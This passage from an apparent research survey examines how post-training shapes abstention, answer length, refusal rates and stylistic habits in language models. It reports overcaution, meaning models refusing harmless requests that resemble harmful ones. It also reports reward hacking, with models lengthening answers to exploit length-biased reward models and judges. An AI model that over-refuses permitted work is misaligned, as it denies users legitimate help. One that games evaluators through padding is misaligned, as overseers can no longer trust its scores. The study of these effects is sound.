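*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether open models follow the grading rule above when the prompt states it, with t as the reward for abstaining. At t = 0.75, telling the models what reply to use for abstaining raised average abstention from 20 to 91 percent. Raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models much more cautious, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Suresh and colleagues likewise found that a general instruction to refuse questions that "should not be answered" raised the share of declined questions by 18 to 41 points, although it gave no criterion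 for choosing them.

These results suggest that stating a better scoring rule in a prompt can make a model abstain more often without making it better at choosing when to abstain. They don't refute the argument about grading, which mainly concerns incentives during training and model development. None of these experiments varied both the grades and the wording of the examples, so their relative importance in a full post-training run is still unknown.

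## Length and verbosity

Verbosity is text that makes an answer longer without making it more correct, complete or clear. Hedges, caveats, examples, headings and restatements of the question all add length, though some of that length helps the reader. Few developers intend to teach verbosity, but a model can learn it from example responses, preference data or the way the training software averages its loss.

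### Measuring length and verbosity

Measuring length only takes a count of tokens, words or characters. Measuring verbosity also requires a judgement about how much text the prompt needed. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, make that judgement in advance. Their benchmark, YapBench, pairs each of 304 prompts with the shortest answer they considered correct, clear and sufficient. A response's score is its excess length in characters:

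excess length = max(0, response length − length of the shortest sufficient answer)

The shortest sufficient answer to "Freezing point of water in Celsius?" is "0", which is one character. A 147-character response that adds the temperature in Fahrenheit and a note about impurities scores 146, for its 146 extra characters.

This works only for prompts where a short answer is clearly sufficient. For other prompts, researchers can pad an answer without adding information and check whether a judge or a reward model prefers the padded version.

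### Copying the length of the examples

SFT moves the length of a model's answers toward that of its training examples. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports average lengths for Llama 3 8B on 50 grade-school math problems. The base model wrote 289 characters per answer, and the training answers averaged 457. After SFT on 1,000 examples, the model averaged 426. Preference training applied directly to the base model gave 568 characters, more than the training average, and the answers often rambled. When SFT on 1,000 examples came first, the average after preference training was 446.

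A teacher model can pass on its habits in the same way, through the examples it writes. In *π²* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on long reasoning traces had a distribution of output lengths very similar to that of its much larger teacher.

Models that learn to write longer responses from their training data sometimes reason better too. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) found that longer responses generally went with higher accuracy on two reasoning datasets. On a third, ordinary SFT taught the model to copy the length and tone of the dataset's long monologues. Its responses were longer than those from any other method tested, but substantially less accurate.

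*Minimum Tuning to Unlock Long Output from LLMs with High Quality Data* (2024) describes earlier work which concluded that the length of the longest answers in an SFT set effectively caps how much a model can write. Only about 0.1 percent of answers in the chat data in question were longer than 2,000 words.

Models learn more than length from long examples, however. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) fine-tuned models on the 1,000 longest answers in a public dataset. After early training, one model's responses became steadily shorter while its win rate against other models kept rising. The paper suggests that the model was also learning to structure its responses better.

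### From a slight preference to much longer answers

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that RL from human preferences makes answers longer, but they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked length through the whole process, training Llama 7B models with PPO, a standard RL algorithm, on three preference datasets. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, rated by people; Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD has conversations with automatically generated preference pairs.

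| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs in which the longer response was chosen | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before RL, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer after RL, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |

Longer responses won only a modest majority of the comparisons, but the reward models' scores followed length closely. The earlier calculation showed that optimization can amplify a 60 percent majority even when the reward model fits it exactly. In this case, the reward models themselves relied on length more than the raw majorities suggest.

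One reason is that the preferences were hard to predict from anything but length. The WebGPT reward model picked the chosen response 61.5 percent of the time, not far above the 55.7 percent for a rule that always picks the longer one. Singhal and colleagues also tracked the reward models' confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. When a model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, even when that was the wrong choice.

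To test whether the data caused answers to grow longer, the researchers removed pairs until chosen responses were longer than rejected ones as often as they were shorter, and by similar amounts. On Stack, this lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.55 to −0.09. RL then produced answers averaging 148 tokens, shorter than before RL, and AI judges preferred them to the standard model's answers 57 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the imbalance in the data caused the growth on Stack. Balancing worked less well elsewhere. The correlation on RLCD fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the WebGPT reward model's accuracy dropped almost to chance.

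### Comparing answers of similar length

RL raised the average reward on all three datasets. To find out how much of the increase came from longer answers, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide. The average reward within each band should rise if training improves answers in ways other than length, but not if it only moves answers into bands where rewards were already higher.

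Here is an invented example with two bands and 100 answers at each stage:

| Band | Answers before | Average reward before | Answers after | Average reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.30 |
| Long | 20 | 1.00 | 80 | 1.10 |
| All | 100 | 0.36 | 100 | 0.94 |

The overall average rises by 0.58, but the average within each length band rises by only 0.10. About 17 percent of the gain (0.10/0.58) is therefore independent of length. The other 83 percent comes from answers moving to the long band.

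By this method, longer answers accounted for 98 percent of the gain on WebGPT, 73 percent on RLCD and 47 percent on Stack. The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, the lengths overlapped more, and the shares were 85 percent on WebGPT and 81 percent on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues summarize the share for these two datasets as 70 to 90 percent. They suggest that Stack differs partly because its answers were already close to the length limit.

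The band method credits length with everything that changes along with it. A longer answer may earn a higher reward because it contains more facts. Singhal and colleagues therefore trained other models with no learned reward at all, only a formula that pays more as an answer approaches a target length L:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The table shows how often AI judges preferred each model's answers to those of the SFT model:

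| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| RL with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight SFT answers, no RL | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training with the learned reward models worked no better overall than training toward a target length. But length alone didn't determine which answers the judges preferred. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave longer answers than the model trained with the formula, but those answers won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for diverging from the starting model prevented repetitive padding, so the model had to be more descriptive to write longer answers. The experiment is strong evidence against those reward models, but weaker evidence that the added length was useless.

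### Length in direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it lengthens answers too. For *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset. Chosen responses in the dialogue data averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5 percent. In the summarization data, the difference was about 8 percent. Models trained with ordinary DPO wrote answers about twice as long, far outside the range of lengths in the data. On dialogue, most of this growth happened within the first tenth of a pass through the data.

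DPO implicitly assigns each response a reward, based on how much more probable training has made it. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between this reward and length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the variation in reward on responses the trained models wrote. Checking the model on its training data would therefore not have revealed the cause. *Preference learning in shades of gray* found that chosen and rejected responses had nearly equal average lengths, and concludes that length alone cannot separate them. Park and colleagues' result shows that a small length gap in the data can still lead to much longer answers.

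Their correction subtracts α times a response's length from the reward that the model is trained to maximize. In the DPO loss, this adds a term to the margin m, the measure introduced earlier of how far training has shifted the odds toward the chosen response:

loss = −ln σ(m + α(chosen length − rejected length))

Suppose α is 0.01 and m = 0. If the chosen response is 100 tokens longer, the length term is 1 and the push toward the chosen response falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If it is 100 tokens shorter, the push rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns more from pairs in which the shorter response won and less from pairs in which length could explain the preference.

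The corrected models stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. At similar average lengths, they had higher win rates than ordinary DPO models, by close to 20 percent on dialogue and 15 percent on summaries. With β held fixed, the correction did not significantly change win rates, although the judge was GPT-4, which favours long answers. Park and colleagues tested only one small model on two datasets.

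*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes part of the verbosity to the DPO objective. The margin adds up changes in log-probability over every token, so a longer response has more terms that can change it. The paper's modified objective shortened answers by 10 to 40 percent while improving performance.

### Length that comes from averaging the loss

RL can lengthen answers for a reason found in neither the data nor the rewards. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, examined Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm described earlier that compares several responses to the same question. A response that does better than its group gets a positive weight, and one that does worse gets a negative weight. GRPO then divides that weight by the number of tokens in the response:

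| Response | Weight per token, 100 tokens | Weight per token, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Right, with a weight of +1 | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong, with a weight of −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |

Dividing the penalty for a wrong answer by its length gives each token of a short answer ten times the penalty of each token in an answer ten times as long. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among right answers, dividing the reward by length favours short ones.

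Liu and colleagues' corrected version, Dr. GRPO, divides by the same constant for every response and drops a scaling step that gives some questions extra weight. They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on mathematics problems with each algorithm. Answers grew longer under both as rewards rose, so some of the growth accompanied real learning. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after progress had slowed. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter.

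The same division by length appears in five open-source versions of PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where every training sequence has the same length and the division is harmless. One of the five is TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, so some of the growth in length they measured may have come from the software. The software can't explain all of the growth, because answers became shorter when they balanced the Stack data.

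Estimates of the effect's size differ. *R²PO* (2026) found that wrong answers grew from 281 to 295 tokens between an early and a later point in GRPO training, while right answers stayed at 212. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the effect minor in GRPO, where positive and negative weights roughly balance, but larger in GSPO, a related algorithm. The role of wrong answers is better established. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both right and wrong responses produced longer outputs than training on right ones alone.

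The data still affect how strong this mechanism is. Harder questions lead to more wrong answers, and *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) argues that wrong answers push length up until the model can solve most of the questions. Two developers using the same algorithm and reward rule could therefore get answers of different lengths by choosing different questions.

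### Correcting evaluations for length

Developers often compare chat models by having another model judge their answers. If the judge favours length, developers who select for high scores will also select for long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) studied a benchmark that compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9 percent of comparisons with its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3 percent when told to give as much detail as possible.

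Their correction fits a formula to the judge's past decisions:

P(win) = σ(model effect + length effect + instruction effect)

The length effect is a fitted coefficient times tanh(d), where d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation. Tanh levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. Dubois and colleagues set the length effect to zero to get the corrected win rate. Suppose two models are otherwise equal, the coefficient is 1 and one model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The longer answer's predicted win rate is 68 percent, which the correction reduces to 50 percent.

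After correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the improvement was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, moved up the ranking. The largest drops were among open models trained on human preferences, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers.

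The correction was less effective for some weaker models. An older GPT-4 version ranged from 9.4 to 23.2 percent before correction and from 21.6 to 33.8 percent after it, so its swing shrank only from about 14 points to 12. Developers could also try to game the correction by truncating the answers their model does badly on, so that the losses look like an effect of length. Dubois and colleagues added a mild restriction on the length coefficient to prevent this.

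A more basic limit is that the formula treats length as something to remove. If one model's answers are longer because they contain more useful information, the correction may take away credit they deserve. It also leaves other biases in place, such as a preference for lists.

### Whether longer answers deserve to win

Readers may want fuller answers. In the *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) data, short responses are more common among the rejected ones. The paper defends this by arguing that detail is crucial in long-form writing and that longer responses often contain more useful information. Ettinger and colleagues similarly kept the extra length in their reasoning data but limited it in chat.

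Longer answers usually contain more content, so counting how often they win can't show whether a judge prefers length itself. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, separated length from content using two kinds of answer pairs. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In another 25, one answer was cut off, so the longer one was more complete.

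The score for the expanded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one:

| Judge | Score on expanded pairs |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

On the cut-off pairs, all five judges chose the complete answer 88 to 100 percent of the time. Three judges therefore rewarded expansion that added little, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured useful length but not padding. Claude's preference for concise answers is slight, since −0.12 means six more verdicts for the shorter answer out of 50. All five judges date from 2025 or earlier.

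Some recent reward models penalize length too much. Fein and colleagues gave the five reward models described earlier a choice between a right and a wrong solution to grade-school mathematics problems. The right solution averaged 171 words in its concise form and 477 in a deliberately verbose one. The older DeBERTa model was at chance when the right solution was concise but usually chose it when it was verbose. Several newer models had the opposite bias, which led them to prefer some concise wrong solutions to verbose right ones. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove the earlier bias toward length.

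These newer models don't favour brevity everywhere. On RewardBench 2, a broad set of prompts and responses, the correlation between reward and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and still 0.27 for a recent Skywork model built on Llama. Preferring a wrong answer because it is shorter is clearly a bias, but these positive correlations don't prove one, since the longer responses may also have been better. Lamparth and colleagues found that length penalties during RL can leave a model overconfident.

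Readers' preferences also depend on the question. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred simple explanations for simple events and more complex ones only when the subject required them. The case for longer answers is therefore much stronger for reports and difficult problems than for requests for a single fact.

### Excess length in recent chatbots

YapBench covers the cases where that defence is weakest. Its prompts are unclear messages such as "42", factual questions with one short answer, and coding requests that need a single line. Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models available around the end of 2025. They took each model's median excess length in each category and averaged the three. The table shows a selection:

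| Model | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97 | 218 | 51 | 23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226 | 335 | 87 | 257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 426 | 235 | 303 | 741 |
| GLM 4.5 | 1,427 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model in the table, was the least verbose of the 76. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek V3.2 praised the question, then covered Alexander Fleming's holiday, wartime production and the Nobel Prize. GPT-5 had a median excess of 9 characters on factual questions but 273 on unclear messages, where a request for clarification would have been enough.

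The benchmark can't show whether a model's answers are too short for harder questions, and which answer counts as the shortest sufficient one is partly subjective. Borisov and colleagues sent the prompts without the system instructions that many products add, so users of those products may see shorter or longer replies than the benchmark measured.

Newer models were slightly more verbose on average, but release date explained only about 4 percent of the variation (a correlation of 0.21). OpenAI's models show no steady trend, with overall scores of 51 for GPT-4, 253 for GPT-4 Turbo, 167 for GPT-4o and 87 for GPT-5.2. Greater ability evidently doesn't require longer answers to simple questions. Borisov and colleagues attribute the differences in verbosity largely to post-training.

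## How often a model refuses

Developers want a model to refuse nearly all harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones. An overall refusal rate counts both kinds of refusal together, so it can hide a failure at either aim. Suppose two models each receive 1,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, and each refuses 100. The first refuses 95 harmful requests and 5 harmless ones, while the second refuses 40 harmful requests and 60 harmless ones. Both have a refusal rate of 10 percent, but the second complies with 60 harmful requests and the first with only 5.

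Researchers therefore report two rates. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the released chat versions of four small models on harmful requests and on harmless lookalikes, such as a question about where to shoot a good photo:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 7% |
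| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 31% | 4% |

Gemma ranks first on the harmful requests and last on the lookalikes. Lookalikes are rare in everyday use, so all four models would refuse ordinary requests at far lower rates than those in the last column.

### The number and mix of refusal examples

In an early study, *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured how refusal examples change a model. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions with machine-written answers, and added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, most of them refusals. Without these safety examples, the model gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less harmful. With 2,000, however, the model responded overcautiously to more than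 half of 50 safe prompts that resembled unsafe ones.

Those 2,000 examples made up 9 percent of the training set. The model still answered general instructions, whereas a model that had learned only the overall rate would have refused about 9 percent of them. This model had learned a refusal rate that depended on the type of request, but it applied the rate for harmful requests too widely. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training set had too few harmless requests that resembled harmful ones for the model to learn where to stop refusing.

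Later results support them. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, compared safety datasets of different sizes and compositions. TRIDENT-Edge, one of these datasets, has no harmless lookalikes. The table shows averages over several tests of a Llama 3.1 model:

| Safety data | Examples | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Harmless lookalikes refused |
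|---|---|---|---|
| Random part of TRIDENT-Edge | 2,400 | 2% | 52% |
| All of TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2% | 49% |
| Half harmful requests, half lookalikes | 2,400 | 4% | 28% |

Using about eight times as many safety examples hardly changed over-refusal in the Llama model but raised it from 35 to 40 percent in a Qwen model. The mixed set nearly halved over-refusal in the Llama model, but the share of unsafe responses roughly doubled from a low level. The harmless requests that resemble harmful ones may not account for all of the drop in over-refusal, because Li and colleagues also selected the harmful requests in the mixed set for variety.

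Diluting the refusals with ordinary examples reduces over-refusal less than adding harmless examples worded like the refused requests. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), models still over-refused strongly after training with about 22,000 generic Alpaca examples, while 248 matched examples reduced over-refusal substantially. The generic examples make refusals a much smaller share of the dataset, but few of them resemble the refused requests, so they barely change the refusal rate among training requests with similar wording.

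### The wording of refusal examples

Models copy the style of refusal in their training examples. Bianchi and colleagues found that MPT-7B-Chat often answered malicious instructions with "I'm not sure what you're asking", a common evasion in HH-RLHF, one of its training datasets.

Kim and Kim tested whether wording also affects which requests a model declines. They trained four base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' data. Most responses to these requests open with a refusal statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", and then give a reason. Kim and Kim made three versions of the data, with only the statement, only the reason, or both. In the reason-only version, the response to a request about counterfeiting explains that counterfeiting is illegal and carries severe penalties, without saying that the model won't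 help.

The table shows the share of harmless lookalikes that each trained model answered:

| Base model | Statement only | Reason only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 65% | 40% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 55% | 76% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42% | 71% | 47% |

These models complied with at most 6 percent of the requests in each of two harmful sets, so removing the statement reduced over-refusal with little loss of safety. Response length doesn't explain the difference. When Kim and Kim kept only the first sentence of each reason, the responses were about as short as the bare statements, but the models still answered 66 to 74 percent of the lookalikes.

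The share of lookalikes that models answered was also 9 to 15 points higher when the reasons named the requested act than when they referred vaguely to "this kind of behaviour". A specific reason gives the model more information about what made the request harmful.

Much of the statement's effect seems to come from its position and repetition. Moving it from the beginning of the response to the end increased the share of lookalikes answered by 7 to 16 points. Putting "Thank you for asking!" before every reason reduced the share by 6 to 24 points compared with reasons alone, even though the phrase isn't a refusal. Replacing the usual statements with 15 differently worded ones increased the share for three of the four models, but none answered as many lookalikes as with reasons alone.

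A fixed opening makes the model more certain how to begin. On the lookalikes, the entropy of Llama's first token was 0.25 after training on both parts and 0.84 after training on reasons alone. Kim and Kim used greedy decoding, which could select a shared refusal opening over answers that begin in more varied ways, as in the earlier example with "Sorry". Testing with random sampling would show how much of the over-refusal comes from this effect.

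Wording also changes how much the number of examples matters. Kim and Kim increased the harmful requests from 256 to 2,048 without adding Alpaca examples, so harmful requests rose from 20 to 67 percent of the dataset. With bare statements, the share of lookalikes that Llama answered fell from 46 to 18 percent. With reasons alone, it barely changed, from 65 to 66 percent. In the other three models, though, the same increase with reasons alone raised over-refusal by 9 to 15 points.

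The measured benefit of removing refusal statements may be too large, because the automatic judge counted any response to a lookalike prompt as a refusal if it contained a disclaimer, even when a useful answer followed. This rule would raise the measured refusal rate more for a model trained to begin with an apology. Kim and Kim compared the judge's ratings with human ratings only for a model trained on reasons alone, so they did not check whether the judge was equally accurate for all versions.

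### Losing refusals during ordinary fine-tuning

Refusal can also weaken when developers fine-tune a finished chat model on ordinary data. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained small adapters for seven chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They used three datasets of instructions and two of narrower tasks, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points:

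| Fine-tuning data | Contents | Runs with weakened refusal | Median change in harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | General instructions | 21 of 21 | +22 points |
| Dolly | General instructions | 18 of 21 | +22 points |
| Code-Alpaca | Coding instructions | 15 of 21 | +15 points |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 3 of 21 | 0 points |
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 0 of 21 | −1 point |

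Harmful compliance also rose by 2 to 10 points in the nine instruction-data runs that missed the threshold. All three GSM8K runs with weakened refusal used OLMo 2 13B, whose compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

Runs with the same model and dataset but different random seeds differed in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. After training on Code-Alpaca, for example, Qwen3 14B complied with 10, 13 or 36 percent of the harmful requests, depending on the seed. A developer who tests only one run could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about a dataset.

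Other studies found more damage from narrow tasks. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks and disputed the earlier view that such training rarely makes a model harmful by accident. Refusal fell more in the model that started with the weakest safeguards, and the loss usually grew with the size of the training steps. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Llama kept its refusals after training on GSM8K in Cao and colleagues' experiments, so the difference in damage between instruction data and narrow tasks depends on the training setup as well as the data.

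### Does the model absorb a rate of compliance?

SFT teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data. In ordinary fine-tuning data, nearly every prompt gets an answer, so the model may learn to answer everything.

MedQA weakened refusal in none of the seven models and GSM8K weakened it in only one, which counts against the overall rate of compliance as the explanation. Like the other three datasets, these two contain an answer to every question, and Cao and colleagues used 1,600 examples from each dataset. If the rate of compliance were responsible, all five should have weakened refusal by similar amounts.

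A separate refusal rate for each kind of prompt fits the results better than a single overall rate. Many harmful requests have the same form as Alpaca's instructions to write, list or explain something, while few resemble a word problem or an exam question. Alpaca could teach a model to comply with open-ended instructions, including harmful ones, while GSM8K teaches it only to solve word problems. Cao and colleagues did not test this by changing the form of the prompts, but they cite research that links the loss of safeguards to the similarity between fine-tuning data and safety-training data.

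Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. To test this, Cao and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to separate the two kinds of request using each original chat model's activations. They then applied the same probes to 138 fine-tuned models, including some beyond the main experiment.

At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in every model (AUROC of at least 0.9987), including one that complied with 92 percent of the harmful requests. A probe can show that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Part of the score also came from differences between the sources of the harmful and harmless requests. On requests from other sources, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84 percent of the original separation,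 so they probably had not forgotten which requests are harmful.

The larger change came at the last token before the model begins its answer. There, models with weakened refusal kept a median of 38 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87 percent in the other models. Harmful requests had moved toward the harmless ones, and those the model complied with had moved furthest. These models may therefore have forgotten only part of the connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

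The model computes the first word of its response at this position, so the result also fits an explanation based on opening words. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) found that refusal phrases in safety data consistently appear within the first few tokens, and that models trained on such data struggle to refuse later in a response. If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to start with a direct answer, the model may already be past the point where it would normally refuse. Alpaca's openings suit almost any instruction, but a response about robbing a bank is unlikely to start with the first step of an arithmetic solution.

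The timing is also consistent with this. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, most of the change in activations at the last token before the answer had happened by one-eighth of the way through training, when harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. Models also pick up other shared features of style quickly. But Cao and colleagues did not vary the openings of the training answers, and they do not claim that the change in activations causes the loss of refusal. Kim and Kim's experiment with "Thank you for asking!" is more direct evidence that openings affect refusal, although it concerns learning to refuse too much.

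A model could easily learn a conditional rate and new openings together from Alpaca, since the dataset has both open-ended instructions and direct answers. Training on the same instructions with answers that open differently would help separate the two effects. The OLMo 2 results count against both explanations, because training on GSM8K's word problems weakened the model's refusals more than training on Code-Alpaca's instructions did.

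## Style, tone and recurring words

A shared style includes how formal or warm the language is, formatting such as lists and headings, and recurring words and phrases, such as the apologies that open many refusals. Models can pick up these habits from other models' writing, from the people who rate responses, and from rewards that developers added for a different purpose.

### Counting a style

The simplest measure of a recurring word or phrase is its rate per million words, compared with the rate in human writing. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that "testament to" appeared 222 times per million words in a collection of model-written English and 7 times per million in a comparable human collection, a ratio of about 32. The longer phrase "a testament to the" appeared 163 times per million in the model texts and never in the human ones. Even in the model texts, the longer phrase appeared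 only once in about 6,100 words, so someone reading a single answer would probably not see it. It occurred in text from several companies' post-trained models but was rare or absent in text from base models, which suggests that models acquire it in post-training.

Ratios can be misleading for rare words. *Antislop* (2025) found patterns that were up to 85,000 times as frequent in Gemma 3 12B's fiction as in human text. If a word with that ratio made up one in every thousand words of the model's fiction, people would use it about once in 85 million words. The construction "It's not X, it's Y" was at most 6.3 times as frequent as in human writing, but people use it far more often than they would use such a rare word.

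The list of telltale markers also goes out of date. *SlopBench* (2026) scored models on 16 kinds of marker. The median model used six of them, including three of the best known, no more often than humans did in any type of writing where the benchmark measured them. The em dash showed the largest gap between models and humans, though part of that gap may reflect the age of the human texts used for comparison.

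### Copying a teacher's style

Developers often use a stronger model, called a teacher, to write the responses in an SFT set. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, studied what this passes on. They trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations that people had had with ChatGPT and posted online. The table compares LLaMA's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. The last column compares a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit:

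| Measure | Before training | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Includes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Has an authoritative tone | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation models learned ChatGPT's tone but not its knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 17 to 10 percent and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 20 to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. Crowd workers still rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

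Ability did transfer when the data covered the task. Training on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions raised the two scores to 22 and 27 percent. Every conversation in the broad dataset taught ChatGPT's style, but few could have helped with any particular question.

Later results make imitation look more useful. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) examined the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, whose SFT set contains about 2.3 million worked solutions from two teachers. After SFT, the model answered 92 percent of a set of grade-school math problems correctly, up from 56 percent for the base model. But the base model solved at least 94 percent of the problems when given 16 attempts at each. Imitation had mainly made an existing ability more reliable, which fits the view of Gudibande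 and colleagues that fine-tuning helps a model use what it already knows.

### Words that raters favour

Human raters' preferences can also lead a model to use certain words more often. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts written in 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the post-trained model 51.4 times. For "underscore", the rates were 4.3 and 124.9. The post-trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

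To test whether raters might be responsible, Juzek and Ward made 30 pairs of abstracts. The abstracts in each pair had the same subject and similar length, but one had many of the overused words and the other had few. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and excluded nearly half of them, mostly for failing attention checks. The rest chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4 percent of the time.

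Under the earlier formula for preference training with β = 0.1, even this slight majority would raise the rate at which a model writes the favoured version from 50 to 72 percent.

Raters' preferences don't explain every overused word, however. The rate of "nuanced" rose more than 80-fold, yet when the abstract with more overused words contained "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6 percent of the time. Post-training also included SFT, which Juzek and Ward considered an unlikely cause but did not test separately. Their experiment shows that raters can favour overused words, but it did not measure how much of Llama's vocabulary came from its raters.

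It is also unclear why raters would favour these words. Juzek and Ward mention raters' dialects, their youth and the task as possible reasons. Their earlier *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) suggests that rushed raters may judge a text by particular words because that is quicker than judging its content. The idea that the words are more common in raters' dialects still lacks support.

Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied whether models use the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" where it is useful, which is when someone might believe X. Five commercial models used the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as it appeared in a human comparison set. Of 307 uses by the models, 52.8 percent were correct but unnecessary, for example because nothing in the context had suggested X. In a much smaller sample of 33 human uses, the figure was 33.3 percent. Only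 1.3 percent of the models' uses were faulty.

Peng and colleagues then gave five reward models a choice between the original wording and "Y, not X". When the correction was unnecessary, three of them preferred the original in 68 to 77 percent of comparisons, excluding ties. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5 preferred answers that kept the rejected alternative over answers that stated only Y, and no more strongly when the context called for a correction. Evaluators like these reward a model for using the construction more often but don't teach it when the construction is useful. In open models, both SFT and preference training tended to make the construction more common.

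### Answers that become more alike

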